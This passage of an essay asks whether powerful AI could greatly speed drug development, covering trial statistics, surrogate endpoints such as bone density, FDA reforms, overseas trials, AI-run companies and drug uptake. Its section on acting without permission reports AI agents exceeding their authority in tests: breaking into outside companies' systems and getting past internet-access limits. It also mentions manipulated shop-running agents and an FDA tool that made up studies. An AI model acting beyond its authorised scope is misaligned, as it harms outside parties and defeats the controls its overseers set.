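The osteoporosis example supports Teslo's claim that a high success rate doesn't make trials fast. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, because a drug that succeeds in Phase III may still have only a moderate effect. How strong a drug is also depends partly on which outcome it is meant to prevent. A trial published in 2007 found that zoledronic acid cut spinal fractures by 70 percent and hip fractures by 41 percent. Under the formula above, researchers would need 22 spinal fractures to show the first benefit, but 113 hip fractures to show the second.

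Trials can take longer when an effective treatment already exists. If a new drug prevents 70 percent of fractures and an old one prevents 50 percent, a patient on the new drug has 60 percent of the risk she would have on the old one. A trial comparing the two would need about 121 fractures, instead of the 22 needed to compare the new drug with a placebo, and each fracture would take longer to occur because both groups would be taking an effective drug. This would be a problem for Amodei's forecast if AI produced several generations of good drugs for the same disease, unless each was dramatically better than the last.

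Long trials also influence which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research. For blood cancers, the FDA had based about 92 percent of approvals on quickly measured results, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 percent. Even if AI improved drug candidates equally for every disease, companies would still have reason to start with the ones they could test quickly.

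### Measuring bone density instead of fractures

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that regulators accept in a trial in place of the slower outcome that matters to patients. Bone density is an obvious candidate in osteoporosis, because doctors have used bone scans for diagnosis since the 1980s and almost every osteoporosis trial records bone density. Yet a group of academics who began trying to qualify it as a surrogate endpoint in 2013 succeeded only in December 2025, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*.

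A research group collected data on more than 150,000 people from 50 randomised trials. For each trial, they compared how much the drug raised bone density with how much it reduced fractures. Drugs that produced larger gains in density generally prevented more fractures. For fractures of the spine and elsewhere, differences in density explained more than 65 percent of the variation in fracture reduction between trials, a level researchers often call strong. The group also estimated the smallest difference in density that would reliably predict fewer fractures, and refined that estimate in *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density Are Applicable to Trials* (2025).

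The academics spent almost none of the twelve years waiting for patients' bones to change, because they used data from earlier trials. They spent about five years finding data scattered among companies, negotiating access to it and analysing it, on a total budget of roughly $2 million, and then seven years in the FDA's qualification process. An autonomous AI could have done the analysis in days and would have helped greatly in tracking down data sets that had changed owners, but each company would still have had to agree to share its data. For a new kind of measurement, researchers would first have to run the trials.

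The Institute for Progress estimates that trials using bone density would need only 500 to 1,000 patients, cost less than $100 million and take less than 18 months. However, the measure that the FDA (2025) qualified is the change in hip density after 24 months. The agency says fracture trials take two to five years, so the new measure saves a lot of money and up to about three years of follow-up, but it might save no time compared with the shortest fracture trials.

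Experts had reason to be cautious. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride increased the density of women's spines by about a third but did not prevent fractures, because the new bone was denser but more brittle. Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021) quotes a specialist who says that fluoride would never reach a clinical trial today, since researchers would first test the strength of treated animals' bones. That is probably true, but people added that safeguard after they had learned that denser bone does not always mean fewer fractures.

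Smaller trials can also miss harm. Merck spent 12 years developing the osteoporosis drug odanacatib and tested it on more than 16,000 women. It prevented fractures, but Merck abandoned it after finding that it increased the risk of stroke. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 40 percent increase in strokes, researchers would need to observe about 277 strokes. If 0.5 percent of untreated women had a stroke each year, a two-year trial with 1,000 women would record about 12. Researchers can measure bone density instead of counting fractures, but that doesn't show whether a drug causes strokes.

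### Lab-grown organs and ageing clocks

Teslo's readers object that she underestimates what a very capable AI could invent. One commenter at Asimov Press imagines individual lab-grown organs, or simulations so accurate that researchers could learn from them 100 times faster than from trials and be 99 percent sure that the results would hold in people. Trials might then take only a couple of years. The commenter adds that if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a drug, nobody would need to follow them for fifteen years to see that it worked. Amodei similarly expects better cell and animal models to reduce how often researchers must run another trial.

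Laboratories already have simple versions of these models. In 2022 the company Emulate reported tests of 27 drugs on small chips containing living human liver cells. The chips identified 87 percent of the drugs that damage people's livers and gave no false alarms. Checking the chips was fairly quick because doctors had already learned, over many years, which of these drugs were harmful.

Testing a model on 27 drugs, though, is far from enough to show that it is right 99 percent of the time. Even if it made no mistakes, researchers would have to check about 300 predictions to be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below 1 percent. They might find enough old drugs to do this for liver damage, but for a disease that no drug has ever slowed, they have no successes to check against and so can't know whether the model would correctly predict that a drug would work.

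Models of single organs also leave out the rest of the body. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that researchers still need living animals to see how several organ systems work together. An AI could connect a lab-grown liver to a lab-grown heart and immune system, but each connection would also have to be checked against what happens in people.

Ageing is the hardest case, because the outcome that matters can take decades to appear. Amodei suggests that researchers may most need reliable biomarkers of ageing that a drug could not improve without also improving health. "Ageing clocks" already estimate a person's biological age from signs such as chemical marks on DNA. Insilico says that patients who took rentosertib became biologically younger on six clocks, but nobody knows whether they will live longer.

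Old blood samples can show whether people with a younger score on an ageing clock live longer, and an AI could check this quickly wherever researchers have kept the samples and recorded the deaths. But a measurement can predict health without being a good target for a drug. People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by about 70 percent, but in a trial of some 15,000 people, those who took it died more often than those who did not, and the company stopped developing it in 2006. Researchers can validate an ageing clock only by changing people's scores with treatments and then checking whether those people stay healthy for longer.

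Researchers would not have to repeat the whole process for every drug. If it took eight years to validate a clock and each later trial took one year, five successive generations of drugs would take 13 years instead of 40. Most of that gain would come after the five to ten years in Amodei's forecast. In the meantime, researchers could use the clock to choose drugs for the first long trial, which would also show whether the clock was reliable.

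## Whether AI can change or avoid slow institutions

An AI would still have faced the FDA's seven-year qualification process, however quickly it had analysed the bone-density data. It could have tried to shorten that process by doing the paperwork faster or by persuading the agency to change its procedure. In other cases, an AI might run its trials in a country with lighter rules or go ahead without permission. Doing the paperwork faster depends mainly on the AI's ability, but the other three routes depend on what people allow or how they respond afterwards.

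### The wait before the first patient

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, gives figures for one such delay in *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), its plan for speeding up early trials. Companies that want to test a new drug in people can first ask the FDA for a meeting, and those that do submit their application an average of 380 days after the request. The FDA then has 30 days to object. Ethics approval, hospital contracts and other requirements can then take up to 13 more months before the first patient enrols.

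Together these take about 26 months, and the FDA's 30 days are roughly 4 percent of that. This total describes a slow case because it adds an average to a maximum. Still, the formal decision people usually mean when they complain about regulators takes little of the time.

Companies spend part of the 380 days on tests that the FDA does not need at this stage. HHS admits that the agency never clearly explained what it required for a first trial, so companies guessed, and sent too much for fear of a refusal. Harpreet Singh, a former head of one of the FDA's cancer divisions, blames the later delays mainly on hospitals and their ethics boards. She told BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that the FDA is not the main source of delay in early trials. (An IND is the application to begin testing a drug in people.)

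### Doing the paperwork faster

Regulators already use AI for paperwork. In 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a language-model tool that helps staff read, summarise and write reports. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reports that about 1 percent of the agency's staff regularly used generative AI in early 2025 and more than 80 percent did about a year later. In early pilot projects, some administrative tasks went from ten days to 20 minutes. In December 2025 the FDA also gave its staff AI agents to help with product reviews, inspections and meeting management.

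Drug companies use similar tools. Anthropic, which sells the software, says Novo Nordisk can use it to draft a clinical study report, the long document that describes a trial's results, in ten minutes instead of more than ten weeks. Someone still has to check the draft.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that about 45 percent of the time between Phase I and the application for approval is spent on paperwork and administration. If he was right and AI removed all of it, drugs would get through this stage about 1.8 times as fast. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, hoped to cut the time by 20 to 40 percent with a pilot in which the agency receives trial data as trials happen, starting with AstraZeneca and Amgen. To reach 40 percent by cutting administration alone, AI would have to eliminate almost nine tenths of it. Makary and Walsh were both promoting the pilot when they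 gave these figures.

The time people spend checking the AI's work limits how much time it saves. FDA employees told CNN in 2025 that Elsa made up studies, and Walsh acknowledged that this could happen. When the FDA released a new version in May 2026, it stressed that human experts verify Elsa's inputs, its analysis and how staff use the results (FDA, 2026). If AI writes a draft in 20 minutes instead of ten days, but an expert needs two days to check it, the task still takes about two days. If the AI were more reliable, the check could be shorter, or the agency might inspect only a sample of the work.

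Using AI to write applications faster can also lengthen the queue for review. Suppose a group of reviewers can handle 100 applications a year and receives 90. If AI doubles the number of applications but makes the reviewers only one and a half times as productive, the backlog grows by 30 applications a year. The FDA is already short of staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports more than a thousand vacancies in November, after layoffs and early retirements the year before.

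Teslo thinks AI can help "at the margins" by drafting applications, choosing hospitals and matching patients to trials. But she doesn't expect trials to get much faster or cheaper without deep reform. She may underestimate how much of the delay comes from avoidable work. HHS cites a study in which 45 percent of the changes companies made to their trial plans after submitting them were at least partly avoidable. An AI that caught those mistakes beforehand would save time without any rule change. AI could also help with hospital budgets, which can take several months to negotiate, although a standard contract that both sides reuse would save much of that time without AI.

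### Persuading institutions to change their rules

The FDA made or proposed several changes to how it regulates drugs in 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for selected companies, promising them a decision on a finished application within one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. In December it proposed fewer animal studies for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs. In June 2026 it published a draft policy that repeated its preference for approving drugs based on one main trial instead of the two it had traditionally expected. It also began explaining which data companies can leave out of a first application.

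A pilot scheme for first trials followed on 15 September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Hospitals, universities and other research organisations with FDA approval help a company prepare its application and review it. The company submits the application in parts, so the agency can start reading before the last part is ready. The FDA hopes that its changes to early trials will save 6 to 12 months per drug. In November its acting commissioner spoke of strong public interest in the pilot (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*), but that interest does not show that the pilot saves time.

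Officials disagree about who deserves credit for the reforms. One told Fierce Biotech (*Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials*) that the work began long before Makary resigned in May 2026 and that career staff led many of the efforts. Karim Mikhail, who was then running the FDA's division for vaccines and other biological products, wrote in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that President Trump and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had ordered the agency to act. Both said the motive was that the United States was losing early trials to China. Neither said that an AI proposed the reforms or argued for them.

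An AI could still make a better case for reform than people have. It might read every past application to the FDA and find which types of animal studies have never changed a decision. These applications are confidential, so the FDA would have to run the analysis itself or give someone access, but a cautious official would find the result hard to ignore. If an institution is slow because nobody knows which of its steps are useful, an AI could find out.

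When a trial involves 20 hospitals, each hospital's ethics board may review the plan separately and ask for its own changes. The chief executive of one drug company told BioSpace that a single central review could save 6 to 12 months. In 2022 the FDA proposed requiring central review for most such trials, and four years later HHS was still considering the proposal. Everyone involved already understands the argument for central review, but Heidi Gertner, a lawyer who works with drug companies, told BioSpace that boards do not usually want to give up oversight of research on their own premises. They have reason to keep it, because the hospital's own doctors and lawyers will have to answer for it if a participant dies.

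An AI that persuaded the head of an agency might also have to persuade the next one. Makary and Walsh, who had promoted AI at the FDA, both left in 2026, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes a specialist who found it unclear who was now in charge of the effort. The agency got a new acting commissioner after Makary, and another in December. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

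MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists improving slow-moving institutions among the tasks that are feasible only if people start before the acceleration begins.

### Running trials in another country

A company that finds American rules too slow can run early trials in Australia. For most early trials there, an ethics committee reviews both the ethics and the science, and the company notifies the national regulator instead of asking its permission. The regulator can still inspect the trial or stop it. Teslo reports an estimate, based on informal interviews with people in the industry, that hospitals there can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as in the United States. Australia also attracts small companies by refunding part of their research spending.

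China reduced a large backlog of drug applications after reforms in 2015 and changed its rules again in 2025. HHS says that Chinese companies now move from early discovery to an application for human trials 50 to 70 percent faster than companies elsewhere. For some new treatments, such as cell and gene therapies, a doctor in China with funding can begin a small trial without going through the national drug reviewers. HHS concedes that this involves "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control".

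| | United States | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Has 30 days to object | Receives a notification | Reviews in a similar time to the US |
| Ethics review | Often a separate board at each hospital | A committee that also reviews the science | Enough, for some new treatments, to begin a doctor-led trial |
| Time to start | Up to 13 months after the FDA's 30 days | Under 70 days from the final trial plan | Within 12 weeks of applying, by commitment |

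The times in the last row do not all start at the same point, so they show a large gap but not its exact size. Mikhail compares whole trials and says a Phase I trial can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. Companies have responded to the difference. Mondaq's *Operation TrialBlazer* estimates that the American share of the world's Phase I trials fell from about 45 percent in 2010 to about 25 percent recently, while China's rose from about 5 to about 30 percent, though its sources count trials differently.

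An autonomous AI could choose among countries more carefully than most companies do, and file applications in several languages on the same day. The saving would be greatest for research that needs several small trials in a row. If each trial took a year to set up in the United States and six months in Australia, a series of four would finish two years sooner. For a single drug that takes ten years to develop, saving six months at the start would shorten that time by 5 percent. The AI would also learn from the first patients earlier, even if no other regulator looked at the data.

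Regulators do not always accept evidence from trials in other countries. The FDA can accept a foreign trial if the researchers followed recognised standards and its inspectors can check the records. It also considers whether the results apply to American patients, who may differ from the participants in their genes, their other illnesses or the treatments they would otherwise get. In 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the lung cancer drug sintilimab needed further trials before approval, because the main study had taken place entirely in China and had compared the drug with a treatment that American doctors no longer considered the best. The FDA rejected sintilimab, but the next year it approved a similar drug, toripalimab, based on trials in Asia, for a cancer that is rare in the United States and had no approved treatment there.

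Politics may further restrict this route. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) describes calls in Congress for a law that would stop the FDA from considering certain Chinese data when a company applies to begin human trials. Supporters cite patient safety, human rights and the influence of the Chinese government. Negotiations over the fees that drug companies pay the FDA have also touched on charging more for applications without American trial data. If the rules changed during a trial in China, the FDA might not consider its data, even if an AI had run the trial well.

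A few places go further than Australia. Próspera, a special zone on the Honduran island of Roatán that writes many of its own rules, has let a start-up give people an experimental gene therapy that the FDA has not approved. A 2025 Montana law lets licensed clinics sell patients drugs that have completed only Phase I trials. These places grant permission quickly, but they do not necessarily produce good evidence. People who pay for a treatment know they received it, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how they would have fared otherwise. The permission may not last, since Honduras's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that zones like Próspera were unconstitutional.

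### Whether competition between states would break resistance

People who hold the fast view reply that if powerful AI can cure diseases and multiply production, a country that lets it work freely will pull ahead, and the others will have to relax their rules or fall behind. On this argument, pressure from one permissive country is enough, so nobody has to persuade every regulator. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China both create special economic zones where AI can direct the building of a robot economy without the usual red tape.

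Drug trials offer some support for the idea that competition pushes institutions to reform. HHS gives foreign competition as the reason for its reforms, noting that global companies spent more than $137 billion in 2025 on licensing drugs and other assets from China. But China's share of Phase I trials passed America's in 2021, and the FDA launched its pilot in September 2026. If competition caused the reform, it took five years to produce a pilot, at least half the time in which Amodei expects a century of progress. The response would presumably be quicker if a rival had a cure for dementia rather than a larger share of early trials.

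Nuclear power is a harder test, and Amodei lists it among the technologies that work well but have had much less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears. After the oil crisis of 1973, France ordered dozens of reactors, and by 1990 it got about three quarters of its electricity from them. Neighbouring Germany could see the results for decades, but it closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy scarce and expensive. In the United States, two new reactors in Georgia came into service about seven years late, at roughly twice their original estimated cost, while Chinese builders typically finished theirs in five to seven years. In 2025, Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

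Regulation was only one of the causes. American builders were also out of practice at building reactors and had trouble financing them. Even so, the history fits poorly with the idea that a rival's success forces reform within a few years. Under pressure from abroad, France changed quickly, the United States changed only after decades, and Germany moved in the opposite direction.

Teslo's comparison with housing suggests why the response varies so much. London is short of homes although the technology to build them is old, and she blames planning rules and residents who object to construction nearby. A city that refuses new housing loses workers to cheaper places, but residents who already own homes lose little and may gain from rising prices. Competition works best on people who are hurt when their side falls behind. The health secretary has to explain to voters why trials are moving to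 China, but a hospital's ethics board does not, and it has more to fear from a death in a trial than from losing the trial to Melbourne. This may be why the FDA's own procedures have begun to change sooner than the boards' have.

Rivalry can also make governments more restrictive, as in the proposals to exclude Chinese data and charge higher fees. A government that fears a competitor may speed up its own trials but refuse to recognise the competitor's, and researchers would then have to repeat trials when one could have been enough.

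### Acting without permission

Amodei assumes that powerful AI will be aligned, meaning that its aims fit those of the people it serves, and that it will obey the law. More autonomy would therefore not give it more authority. It could prepare a thousand trials at once, but a refusal would stop it just as it would stop a human scientist. An AI with control of a laboratory and a bank account might go ahead without permission, but in his view that possibility belongs in a discussion of risks, so the benefits he forecasts can't depend on it.

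Scientists who ignore the rules tend to lose more time than they save. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, China tightened its rules on gene editing, and no leading journal published the work. An AI that tested a drug in secret would have similar trouble using the results, because a regulator would have little reason to trust the results if it could not inspect the records or confirm the patients' consent.

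Some AI agents exceeded their authority in 2026, though in computer security rather than medicine. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an OpenAI technical report from August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

Both companies responded by restricting their systems. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after another agent got past limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic halted external security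 evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

The pauses count against the first premise of the fast view, because the agents' autonomy led people to add institutional limits rather than helping the agents get around one. The new limits also applied to work unrelated to the incidents. The pauses lasted a few weeks, which is short by the standards of drug development, and nobody knows how a similar incident in a biology laboratory would have ended. Still, a laboratory that wanted to let an AI order DNA or dose animals on its own would now probably face more questions than it would have a year earlier.

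A good safety record can persuade institutions to give an AI more autonomy. In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for many common drugs without a doctor's approval each time. Doctors first check 250 renewals in each class of drugs. If they find no serious errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1.2 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. A large health system could collect that many repeat prescriptions in weeks. It would take much longer to build a similar record for an AI that approved its own clinical trials, because each trial takes months or years and there are far fewer of them.

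### Companies run by AI

Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow adoption as one of three speed limits, and some defenders of the fast view think autonomous AI would avoid it. If AIs can found and run companies, as Byrnes expects of AGI, they would not have to wait for universities and drug firms to learn how to use them, because their own companies would use AI from the start.

Experiments with such companies have been small. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people restocked the shelves. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. By December newer models were mostly making a profit there. That month *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded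 the AI running a similar shop in their newsroom to give its stock away. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the losses are poor evidence about today's systems. However, an AI-run drug company would face suppliers and competitors with far more to gain from manipulating it than the shops' customers had.

The law does not treat an AI as a person who can own property or sign a contract. Nearly every American state has a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to make a contract that no person has reviewed, but the contract binds the person or company using the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied much the same idea when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about fares. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

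A company can own property and sign contracts, though, and an AI can make the company's decisions. In Delaware, where many American companies register, a corporation's directors must be human, but they could follow an AI's advice on nearly everything. Limited liability companies have looser rules. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could found one, write into its agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then leave, but other lawyers dispute this.

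The loophole hardly matters for science, because one willing owner is enough. Legal status is therefore a weaker barrier than it first appears. The remaining human approvals are more specific. For example, American rules on drug trials require an individual investigator, normally a doctor, to take responsibility for the patients at each site. An AI company would have to find doctors willing to do that, and the ethics boards at their hospitals would still have to approve the trials.

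### Payers, doctors and patients

The claim that an AI company needs no adopters is most convincing for inventions it uses itself. If it invents a better laboratory robot or a faster way to make DNA, it can start using the invention the same week, and its next project will benefit. The claim fails for drugs, because a drug is of no use to the company until someone else agrees to take it.

Amodei expects this to be less of a problem in medicine than elsewhere. He grants that drug development is too cumbersome, but thinks drugs generally reach patients once they are developed. Jankowski, writing on a personal website, objects that Amodei's forecast leaves out the insurers who must agree to pay and the doctors who must learn to trust a new treatment. The post offers little evidence, but one can test the disagreement by looking at drugs that plainly work.

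Amodei can point to the newer drugs for diabetes and obesity. Regulators approved the best-known one, semaglutide, for weight loss in 2021, and by 2024 about one American adult in eight had taken a drug of this type. The drugs spread quickly even though many insurers refused to cover them for weight loss and manufacturers could not keep up with demand. Patients wanted the drugs and could see the effect for themselves, and many paid for them with their own money.

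In late 2013, the FDA approved sofosbuvir for hepatitis C, a virus that slowly destroys the liver. Treatments based on the drug cure more than nine patients in ten, but nine years after the approval, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that only about a third of Americans with a diagnosed infection had been cured. The first version cost $84,000, and many state health programmes would pay only for patients whose livers were already badly damaged. Some also required patients to stop drinking or using drugs first. Other people had no regular doctor, or had no symptoms and did not know they needed treatment. An AI could search medical records for these people, and a company with very low costs could charge far less. Each patient would still have to agree to a blood test, get a prescription from a doctor and take the pills for 8 to 12 weeks.
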